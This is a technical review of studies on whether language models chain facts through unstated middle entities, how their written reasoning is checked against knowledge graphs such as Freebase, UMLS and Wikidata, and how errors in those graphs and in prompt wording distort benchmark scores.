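A two-hop question joins two facts through a middle term it doesn't name. For example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" leaves out Stevie Wonder, who links the song to his mother, Lula. The path tests described earlier had no questions of this kind. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has the concept of a mother, but getting from "poodle" to "warm-blooded" by way of "mammal" also requires joining two facts through an unstated middle term.

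Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the middle entity in three sizes of LLaMA 2, using 45,595 questions built from Wikidata. For example, they read the model's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly it indicated the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then repeated the measurement with "Thriller" as the song. The original wording indicated the middle entity more strongly in about 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

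To test the second hop, they altered the vector so that it favoured Wonder more strongly. The model's predictions then moved closer to the ones it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both steps succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

The 40% is roughly what two unrelated steps would produce, since 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42, so it isn't by itself evidence of a connected process. It is also an average over question types with very different results. There was strong evidence of both steps for up to 23% of the types, and almost none for some others. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Because the researchers compared predictions with one another and not with an answer key, the percentages aren't rates of correct answers.

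In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared questions that models answered correctly with ones they got wrong despite knowing both facts needed to answer. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the vector at the end of "Imagine" into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model wrote "John Lennon", they counted the middle entity as found.

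They found it in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. It was often there even when the final answer was wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, they found it in 46% of the correct cases and 46% of the incorrect ones. This suggests that a model can hold information without using it, which a probe alone would have missed.

The timing may explain the failures. The middle entity usually appeared in early layers and the final answer in later ones. In wrong cases, the middle entity generally appeared later than in correct ones. A model runs through its layers only once for each token it produces, so if it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

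To test this, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. However, they counted an answer as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. The figures show that the model often had the information it needed to answer, but they overstate how many answers someone could correct this way without already knowing the right ones.

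### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a more direct intervention to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers Austin. It could have done so by first identifying the state as Texas, or simply because "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together.

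The researchers built a second model that imitates the first but replaces its neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or capital cities. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

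Because the second model only imitates Claude, the researchers tested the explanation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

If the Texas features had been present but unused, this swap should not have changed the answer. The result is good evidence that the model used its representation of Texas to find the capital, and that the same mechanism works for another state. An equivalent test for categories would replace the model's representation of "mammal" with that of "bird" while it processes "poodle", then check whether it predicts feathers and eggs. None of the category studies above includes such a test.

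The example shows that a model can follow a path, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

### How often models take both steps

A success rate on two-hop questions means little if the model can answer from association. For example, a model that simply links Scarlett Johansson with the United States will correctly answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed this kind of shortcut.

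They built a stricter set of 7,232 questions, keeping a question only if its starting point and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded questions that a model could answer with the starting point removed, and scored each model only on questions where it knew both single facts. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
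|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| The middle entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| The middle entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the questions link two facts through a year (for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born), so the overall figures mostly reflect performance on that one kind of question. Only 166 questions go through a country (for example, what the national anthem is of the country where a university is located). Both models usually made the connection on those, even though the starting point and the answer had probably never appeared together in their training text.

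Yang and colleagues suggest that training data combines facts about countries more often. Whatever the cause, a model that connects facts through countries but rarely through years doesn't seem to have a general procedure for following paths. It may have learned to follow them separately for different kinds of fact.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models go hop by hop or store the combined relation as a unit. In its review of earlier studies, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later layers often fail to use a middle entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

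The weakness can appear even when the model doesn't need to recall any facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. In the study's main set of training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated background text.

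None of these studies gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o. The restriction to direct answers matters at least as much as the models' age. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o write out its reasoning, its score on the strict questions rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Once the model has written down the birth year, it no longer has to find the year and use it in a single pass through its layers.

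## Checking a model's written reasoning against a graph

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can read the intermediate steps instead of searching for them in its vectors. If the model is asked what language people speak in the country that contains Corfu, its text should mention Greece before it answers "Greek". Researchers can then use a knowledge graph to check that Corfu is in Greece and that people there speak Greek. This is a stricter test than an ordinary benchmark, where a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound argument. However, it is difficult for a program to recognise the graph's facts in ordinary sentences, and a model may write down true steps that it didn't use to reach its answer.

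### From written steps to a verdict

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) built such a check for questions that need at least two hops through Freebase. "Chain of thought" means the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers used 1,421 questions from Complex WebQuestions and 1,813 from GrailQA. Both datasets pair each question with a query that retrieves its answer from Freebase. The researchers gave each model five worked examples and required it to number its steps and finish with an answer.

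A program looks for the triple that best matches each step. It first turns every triple into a short sentence. Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT that represents whole sentences as vectors, then makes it possible to compare the step with the triples by meaning. The program takes the ten closest triples and gives each a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the similarity between the two vectors, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure how fully the names of the triple's head and tail appear in the step, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). The triple with the highest score becomes the match.

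The program then puts the matched triples through three tests. If any triple scores below 0.7, the program records a factual error. If every triple passes, it checks coherence, meaning that each triple must begin where the previous one ended. Finally, the answer must be right. A response that passes all three tests has a faithful reasoning path.

One of the published examples asks where the author who published "The Story of My Life" died.

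| What the model wrote | Best match in the graph |
|---|---|
| Helen Keller wrote the book. | The Story of My Life → author → Helen Keller |
| Helen Keller died in Connecticut, USA. | Helen Keller → place of death → Easton |

The two triples connect, but the second match scores only 0.57, so the program records a factual error and classifies the reasoning as unfaithful. Keller's name appears in full, so $\epsilon_h$ is 1, and the other two terms must add up to about 0.71. The answer, "Connecticut", is also marked wrong because the key has "Easton". But Easton is in Connecticut, so the model's statement is true, though less precise than the graph.

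The formula also makes the factual test depend mostly on whether a step names the right two things, and much less on the relation stated between them. If a step names both ends of a triple in full, its score is $(\tau + 2)/3$, which reaches 0.7 when $\tau$ is 0.1. Two sentences about the same pair of things will almost always be that similar, so the false statement "Helen Keller was born in Easton" could match the triple about her death and pass. If one of the names is missing entirely, the score can't exceed 0.67, and the step fails however close its meaning is.

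### How often the program agrees with people

To validate the method, two doctoral students judged 100 ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) responses to questions from Complex WebQuestions. When the program judged reasoning faithful, the students agreed 95.4% of the time. But the program accepted only 83.9% of the responses that the students considered faithful.

These errors are large enough to affect the main result. The program found faithful reasoning in about 36% of all ChatGPT's responses on this question set, but if the error rates from the 100 responses hold for the rest, the true share is about 41%. ChatGPT answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so matching errors could account for roughly 5 points of the 12-point gap between correct answers and faithful reasoning.

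The students worked from the graph's paths and marked a response incorrect if it departed from them. Their agreement shows that the program applies the graph's standard fairly well, but they would presumably have rejected "Connecticut" too. They checked no responses from the other five models or from GrailQA.

### The gap between answers and reasoning

The table gives the F1 scores for answers and for faithful reasoning. OpenAI has never confirmed the size of ChatGPT.

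| Model | Parameters (billions) | Complex WebQuestions: answers | Reasoning | Gap | GrailQA: answers | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen | 7 | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen | 14 | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna | 33 | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
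| LLaMA 2 | 70 | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
| ChatGPT | 175 | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The gap averages 15.76 points on Complex WebQuestions and 16.44 on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

"Incorrect" is too strong for some of these cases. In one, the model had to name the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was also used. It wrote two sentences, both stating that Brazil had used the cruzado, and then correctly answered "Brazilian real". Both sentences match the same triple, so the path never reaches the real and the reasoning counts as incorrect. The model left out a step but wrote nothing false. In the Corfu example, the model also stated one fact twice, but it then added that people in Greece speak Greek, and the paper counts its reasoning as correct.

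The gap is the difference between two totals, but it is also easily misread as the share of right answers with wrong reasoning. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and reasons faithfully on 37, so the gap is 13. If all 37 are among the 50, then 13 of the 50 right answers, or 26%, lack faithful reasoning. If 5 of the 37 led to a wrong answer, then 18 of the 50, or 36%, lack it, but the gap is still 13. The third test should rule out this second case. Yet in one published example, the reasoning is labeled correct even though the answer, Barbados, doesn't match the key, which is the Barbados parish where the singer Rihanna was born.

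Nguyen and colleagues also claim that the gap grows with model size. This is roughly true on GrailQA, but on Complex WebQuestions ChatGPT has the second-smallest gap and the mid-sized Vicuna has by far the largest. The two Qwen models, the only pair from one family, have almost the same gap there.

Even the GrailQA pattern is little evidence about reasoning, because the reasoning scores are so close to zero that the gap nearly equals the answer score, which tends to rise with model size. ChatGPT has the highest ratio of reasoning score to answer score on both datasets, at 74% on Complex WebQuestions and 18% on GrailQA.

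Reasoning scores of 1% to 4% may partly reflect the matching method. About 16% of the GrailQA questions need three or more hops, compared with 2% of the other questions, and each extra step could fall below the 0.7 threshold. To save computation, the researchers also searched only the parts of Freebase that the questions' own queries retrieve, so a different but valid line of reasoning might have no triple to match. Checking even 100 GrailQA responses by hand would show how much of the low score comes from the method.

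### Recognising a good path

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise valid reasoning. They gave each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to derive the answer. The invalid paths had random wrong entities, had their links in the wrong order, or came from a different question.

Without worked examples, the six models scored between 75% and 93% on Complex WebQuestions, and the researchers conclude that models possess the knowledge needed to reason. But the score gives equal weight to the four kinds of path, three of which are invalid, so a program that always answered "no" would score 75%. LLaMA 2 scored 78% while accepting only 19% of the valid paths, so its score is hardly evidence that it could recognise good reasoning.

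Vicuna did much better, accepting 84% of the valid paths and rejecting at least 90% of each kind of invalid path. But it had the lowest reasoning score of the six when it had to write its own steps. This could mean that recognising a path is easier than producing one, or that Vicuna phrased its steps in ways the matching program handled badly. A model can also reject some invalid paths without factual knowledge, since a path with shuffled links visibly fails to connect.

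### Rewarding a model for covering a path

The same comparison can be used to train a model. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used paths from UMLS, the medical graph, to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The training set contained 24,660 multiple-choice questions about patients, which a language model had written from paths of one to three hops.

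Training had two stages. The model first learned to reproduce worked solutions to 19,660 questions. For the other 5,000, it wrote its own solutions, a formula gave each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-reward solutions more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning. The reward has one part for the answer and one for the path:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{path}}$$

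$$R_{\text{path}} = \min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,b,\; 1.5)$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The coverage $c$ is the share of words in the path's entities that also appear in the model's reasoning. The term $b$ is 1 if at least two of those words appear and 0 otherwise. Another factor lowers the path reward for repetitive text.

Suppose the entities on a path contain eight different words and the model's reasoning includes six of them, without repetition. Coverage is 0.75, so the path reward is 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2. The total reward is 1.3 if the answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong.

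| Path words in the reasoning | Reward with right answer | Reward with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Six | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| None | 0.1 | −1.0 |

With the same reasoning, a right answer always scores 1.1 more than a wrong one. But a wrong answer with all the path words scores more than a right answer with none of them.

Coverage also doesn't depend on what the reasoning means. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is not safe in pregnancy" cover the same words on a path from the drug to pregnancy. Kansal and Jha describe the reward as verifying triples, but the formula only counts shared words, without checking the relations or the order of the steps.

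### Longer paths than the model had trained on

The test set had 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops. The four-hop and five-hop paths were longer than any in training. The finished model scored 83.6% overall, while a version trained only on worked solutions to all the training questions scored 76.0%. The finished model led by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop ones.

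The model scored 89.33% on the five-hop questions, its best result for any path length. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths grew longer. Kansal and Jha see this as evidence that their model had learned to combine facts instead of matching familiar patterns.

The comparison favours Kansal and Jha's model, because its training questions came from the same graph and the same question-writing process as the test. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had no such preparation. QwQ-Med-3, a larger model with 32 billion parameters, is a closer comparison because its training data was similar. When both models took a majority vote over 16 attempts, their scores were within three points at four of the five difficulty levels. At the hardest level, Kansal and Jha's model scored 59.1% and QwQ-Med-3 scored 49.7%.

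Memorised paths don't seem to explain the results. Only 1.0% of the test questions share a chain of three triples with a training question, and the model scored slightly lower on those (78.4%) than on questions with no shared triples (82.0%). However, most test questions share at least one triple with the training set, and the model could have learned habits of the question writer that carry over to longer paths. Questions drawn from another medical graph or written by doctors would better test whether it had learned to combine facts in general.

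An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version suggests that the path reward explains only part of the gain:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 70.86% |
| Then rewards for path words only | 79.29% |
| Then rewards and penalties for answers only | 79.54% |
| Then both of these together | 82.20% |

The answer reward alone raised accuracy by 8.68 points, and adding the path reward to it raised accuracy by 2.66 points. With a different answer reward, which didn't penalize wrong answers, adding path coverage lowered accuracy from 79.46% to 68.03%. The result therefore depends heavily on how the rewards are combined. Kansal and Jha don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

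One of their sample responses also suggests that a five-hop question may not need five steps of reasoning. The question describes a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who is losing weight during chemotherapy, and asks what her doctor should consider before prescribing something to build muscle. The question's path through the graph runs from the sarcoma through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The model chose the right option, the risk of birth defects, without mentioning brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Choosing it required little more than the fact that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus.

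The response also includes the false claim that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age". It still receives full marks for accuracy, and the path reward has no term that penalises the error. If many long paths contain unnecessary links like these, the number of hops is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question requires.

### Scoring medical claims one at a time

A medical check has to distinguish a drug that treats a condition from one that makes it worse. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAITH, a program that takes the relation between terms into account. FAITH uses GPT-4o to split a response into separate claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". For each claim, it finds the two terms in UMLS and looks for the shortest path between them. A claim scores higher if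 the path is short, its relations resemble the one in the claim, and the concepts along the way are specific. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

Twenty British clinicians graded a sample of responses to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their judgements at 0.696, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores from BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, correlated at 0.081. FAITH was less reliable at finding the worst claim in a response, with an F1 of 0.62 against the clinicians' choices.

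The scores also help to predict whether an answer is right. When Zhou and colleagues withheld GPT-4o's lowest-scoring responses to MedQA questions, accuracy on the rest improved more than when they used the model's own uncertainty to choose which responses to withhold. So checking claims against the graph can be useful even though the program never checks whether they lead to the answer. But the score averages only the claims the program can match to UMLS. If it matches six claims out of ten, the other four have no effect on the score, even if they are dangerous.

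### Answers with and without graph support

In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026) tested how a model behaves when its prompt includes the relevant part of a graph. The graph was small, with 257 numbered medical claims. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 80 invented scenarios about heart disease, each with four kinds of context. They counted a claim in the response as unsupported if the part of the graph retrieved for that scenario didn't contain it.

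In the worked example, the model recommends lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and makes four claims about what it does. One of them, that the drug lowers LDL cholesterol, is not in the graph, so the unsupported-claim rate is 25%.

| Context in the prompt | Right treatment | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 94.8% | Undefined |
| Treatments, side effects and evidence | 87.3% | 25.9% |
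| Causal pathways | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 11.4% |

The model's treatment decisions scored lower with graph context, but much of the drop comes from how they were scored. Some scenarios were designed to lack enough evidence for a confident choice. The model recognised this every time, but with any kind of graph context, its treatment decisions in those scenarios scored zero. The published averages imply that, with the fullest context, it chose correctly in all 70 other scenarios.

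The fullest context also produced the fewest unsupported claims, but the study gives no rate for the model without the graph, so it can't show that adding the graph reduced them. In two conditions, the prompt contained the causal pathway that the scoring program was looking for, so the model could copy it. Mumtaz and colleagues measure how well a model keeps to the evidence it is given. That matters for a medical assistant, but it is weak evidence about what the model understands without help.

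Another way to separate the two kinds of answer is to record where a system got each one. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did this in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* for systems in which a language model chooses which links to follow and a program retrieves the results. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model uses its own knowledge to choose among results from the graph, and 0 if it comes only from the model. The Knowledge-Grounded Rate is the average of these scores.

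One question was which of the athlete Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The CCoR system found eight candidate teams in the knowledge graph Freebase, then followed another link to see which had that song. It answered "Washington Huskies football", which matches the answer key. Without access to the graph, the model answered "University of Washington", which is close but isn't a team.

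On WebQSP, a simpler set of Freebase questions, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of 47.7 when it answered directly. Its Knowledge-Grounded Rate was necessarily zero because it had no graph to consult. With CCoR, F1 rose to 78.0 and the rate to 90.4%. Liu and colleagues multiply these two figures to get a combined score, Faithful-F1, of 70.5.

The combined score can't show whether the right answers are the ones with graph support. Suppose a system answers half its questions correctly and takes half its answers from the graph. The product of the two scores is 25% whether all of the right answers came from the graph or none did. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would fix this.

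A high grounded rate also makes the answers less informative about the model's own knowledge, because the graph supplies the facts, though the model still has to choose sensible links, such as "fight song". The model's unaided answers are better evidence of what it knows, but they score zero on this measure.

### Whether the model used the steps it wrote

A model's written reasoning can match the graph even if it played no part in producing the answer. For example, a model that has often seen "Corfu" near "Greek" could produce "Greek" from that association alone, then write a correct explanation about Greece. Many researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer, whether or not it matches a graph.

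Writing out steps can help a model, as it helped GPT-4o with hidden two-hop questions. But a model may not need its written steps on every question, especially easy ones.

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, tested whether models need all their reasoning steps by giving them gradually more of their own reasoning and asking for an answer each time. If a model gives its final answer after seeing only some of the steps, it didn't need the rest. This is good evidence of which steps the model needed but weaker evidence of which it used, since a person might guess "Greek" on seeing "Corfu" and still check which country it belongs to.

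In another test, the researchers picked the most representative of 20 lines of reasoning for each question, then told the model not to reuse the steps or conclusion of that reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy stayed the same in most cases. The models could evidently reach the same answers in other ways, so the original reasoning was not the only possible explanation of how they reached them.

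Revalor and colleagues also found unsound reasoning behind right answers when they checked it without a graph. They compared two ways of choosing an answer from the 20 attempts: taking a majority vote, and picking the attempt whose reasoning was most similar to the others. A human reviewer and Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning in cases where only one method gave the right answer. When only the majority vote was right, the reasoning behind it was sound in 57.6% of cases on average, compared with 79.5% when only the other method was right. These figures cover only questions where the methods disagreed, so the rate for all right answers could be quite different. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger.

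A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. If a model's reasoning says that Corfu is in Greece, a researcher could replace "Greece" with "Italy" and let the model continue. An answer of "Italian" would show that the written step affected the answer, much as replacing Texas with California inside Claude did. If the model still answered "Greek", it might have ignored the step or corrected the mistake, so the researcher would also need examples with invented places, about which the model has no earlier knowledge.

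Kansal and Jha's training rewards a model for including words from the graph's path in its written reasoning, whether or not they influence its answer. After such training, finding those words in the reasoning is weaker evidence that the model followed the path.

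## What agreement or disagreement with a graph can show

Tests that compare a model with a knowledge graph judge the model's answers against the graph, but graphs contain errors. Roy and colleagues took a missed word on a masked path as a sign of a missing concept, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a written step as a factual error if no triple in the graph matched it closely enough. In either case, the model could have been right and the graph wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a model understands a concept either, because the model can also get the expected answer from a memorised sentence or a hint in the question.

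For true-or-false questions, the effect of a faulty graph is easy to work out. Suppose that the graph's answer is right with probability $g$, the model's answer is right with probability $m$, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

$$A = gm + (1-g)(1-m)$$

If the graph is right 90% of the time, a model that never makes a mistake will score only 90%. With the same graph, a model that scores 80% is correct about 87.5% of the time. This correction from 80% to 87.5% fails if the model's mistakes are not independent of the graph's. A model that learned from the same sources as the graph may repeat the graph's errors, which would make its score too high.

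### Wrong links and missing facts

In March 2024, Wikidata's taxonomy implied that a city is a mathematical object. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (Peng, Bonald and Alam, 2024) traces the chain from "city" to "spatial entity" to "geometric object" to "mathematical object". The mistake probably arose because "spatial entity" can mean either something that occupies space or a shape in geometry. A model that correctly denied that cities are mathematical objects would have disagreed with the graph.

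The researchers also counted 35 loops, in which a class turns out to be a subclass of itself, and 500,000 redundant links, about a tenth of the total. Redundant links aren't false, but they make the distance between classes ambiguous. Wikidata recorded an airport as a kind of station both directly and by way of "aerodrome", so "station" is both one hop and two hops from "airport". This complicates any claim about how well models handle longer paths.

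Another fault is confusion between classes and instances, which *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) describes as pervasive. Wikidata lists "scientist" both as a kind of person and as an instance of a profession. Both links are reasonable, but a program that treated them as the same could conclude that Marie Curie is a profession.

*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) shows that these problems remained in May 2026, with 36 loops and 511,000 redundant links. It also reports about 6 million violations of Wikidata's own rules about which types of thing a relation can join. Many of these violations are true statements that the rules wrongly exclude. For example, one rule flags the statement that Max, an animal, is known for the film *The Mask*. The rule allows humans and animal actors, but Max is recorded as an "individual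 animal", a broader type that the rule leaves out. Neither cleaning project asked people to judge a random sample of links, so neither provides a value of $g$ for Wikidata.

Both projects used language models to repair the taxonomy. For *WiCleanData*, three models judged each link in both directions, and a majority vote decided whether to keep, cut, reverse or merge. The result is probably a better graph for most purposes but a worse test of language models, because a model's score would partly reflect its agreement with other models. The cleaned taxonomy also still has some odd chains. For example, it places "book" under "communications medium" but also, several links further up, under "state".

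Missing facts can also distort scores. InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about pictures, takes its answers from Wikidata but supplies Wikipedia text as evidence. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) used a language model to compare the two and found that the text did not support about 22% of the answers. A system can read the evidence correctly on such a question and still be marked wrong.

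Question sets made from graphs can be even less reliable. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets by hand and judged 57% correct on average. They judged 49% correct for Complex WebQuestions and 30% for GrailQA, the two sets that Nguyen and colleagues used to compare models' answers with their reasoning. The GrailQA sample had only 60 questions, so its figure could be off by about 12 points either way.

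One question in WebQSP, the dataset that Complex WebQuestions was built from, asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the answer key gives "2005". Another asks who is president of Peru now, and the key gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A model that gave correct answers would be marked wrong on both. A model that answered "2005" to the first would appear to have been trained on the dataset.

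### How far people agree with ConceptNet

In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) had three paid workers rate each of 3,000 random triples from the commonsense portion of ConceptNet, with the relations turned into plain English. The majority accepted 88.6% of the triples, rejected 7.5% and gave no judgement on the rest. Acceptance varied a good deal by relation.

| Relation | Triples that people accepted |
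|---|---|
| UsedFor | 96.3% |
| AtLocation | 89.4% |
| CapableOf | 84.4% |
| HasA | 77.5% |
| PartOf | 71.9% |

The published breakdown has no figure for IsA, the relation that matters most for categories. The standard was also lenient, since a triple passed even if it was only sometimes true. Even so, agreement among the raters, over this graph and three others, was a moderate 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

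Longer paths are more likely to contain an error. If people judge each link independently, they would accept both links of a two-hop path about 78% of the time ($0.886^2$), but only about 52% of the time if both links are PartOf.

A path can also fail because a word changes its meaning partway. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (Zhou, Schockaert and Shah, 2019), a standard method for finding good paths connected "lead" to "poison" through "take" and "give", using "lead" as a verb instead of the metal. The same study found no direct link between "beach" and "sun". The researchers showed 16 people 59 pairs of paths and asked which path in each pair was more natural. Always choosing the majority's favourite would have matched 70.1% of the individual answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This figure is weak evidence of whether people think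 the links are correct, because a path can seem natural without being true and many of the random paths were equally bad. But it does suggest that a model can't be expected to reproduce one particular path that people would not agree on.

### Accepting a triple and supplying its last word

The workers in Hwang and colleagues' study judged complete triples, which is much easier than supplying the one word that the graph contains.

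In the same study, researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the beginnings of 5,000 ConceptNet triples in English and had it write the endings. People accepted 50.3% of them, but the endings shared almost no words with those in ConceptNet, scoring 0.044 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures this overlap. Anyone who had only compared the endings with ConceptNet would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. The model did make many real mistakes, since people rejected 42.1% of its endings.

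After training on ConceptNet triples, the model wrote endings that people accepted 74.5% of the time. None of the test triples began with a word or phrase from the training triples, so the model could not simply have learned the answers from them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this training may teach a model to express what it has already picked up from ordinary text. If so, some of the untrained model's failures came from the unfamiliar task. The trained model's BLEU score was still only 0.155.

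Small changes to the wording of the answer can matter as much. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), changing a correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised the probability a model gave it from 0.04 to 0.94, so a test that accepted only "devoted" would have marked the model wrong.

Many tests of BERT leave out answers longer than one token, which can change which model scores higher. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that KnowBert, a version of BERT with added information about named things, scored 26.2% on LAMA's Wikidata facts, against 31.1% for BERT. KnowBert's creators had reported the opposite order in a test that allowed longer names, and Jiang and colleagues think the inclusion of those names probably explains the different result.

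It may not be the whole reason. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) also used single-token answers, but it limited each model to a list of permitted words and used slightly different questions. KnowBert scored higher on that test, 31.7% to 29.2%. Either way, a gap of a few points between two models on such a test can depend on which answers the researchers allow.

### Relation labels and the wording of a prompt

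Relation names in knowledge graphs are chosen to suit databases, and some are rare in ordinary writing. LAMA's original prompt for category links was "x is a subclass of y". When Jiang and colleagues changed it to "x is a type of y", BERT's accuracy on that relation rose by 22.7 percentage points, although the model had not been taught any new categories. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about an athlete's position added 23.2 points.

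Across all 41 relations, the best single prompts raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a score from any one prompt is a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

That conclusion assumes that a higher-scoring prompt draws out more knowledge, but some prompts score higher only because they suit the answer key, as "was born in" did for places of work. Cao and colleagues found the same with categories. On Wikidata's "instance of" relation, "x is a small y" scored 52.6% and "x is a y" scored 30.2%.

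Judging by Jiang and colleagues' own figures, a better fit with the key seems to account for a good part of their gain. They also calculated accuracy in a way that gives each distinct answer equal weight, so that a model can't do well by guessing the common ones. On this measure, the weighted combination raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 25.7% to 30.7%, a gain of 5 points, compared with 11.6 on the ordinary measure. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new prompts because the researchers had tuned the weights for the ordinary measure, but it still shows that wording has a real effect, though a smaller one than the ordinary measure shows.

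Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested the effect of wording more systematically. They wrote 328 prompts for 38 relations, an average of about nine phrasings per fact. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" with "NBC" should do the same for "Seinfeld premiered on ___". They measured consistency only on relations with a single right answer, because a model asked which country borders Greece could answer Albania one time and Bulgaria the next without contradicting itself.

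The larger BERT gave the same answer to two phrasings of the same question 61.1% of the time. It got 65.7% of the facts right on at least one phrasing but only 29.5% right on every phrasing. A test with a single prompt could therefore classify more than a third of the facts as either known or unknown, depending on the prompt's wording.

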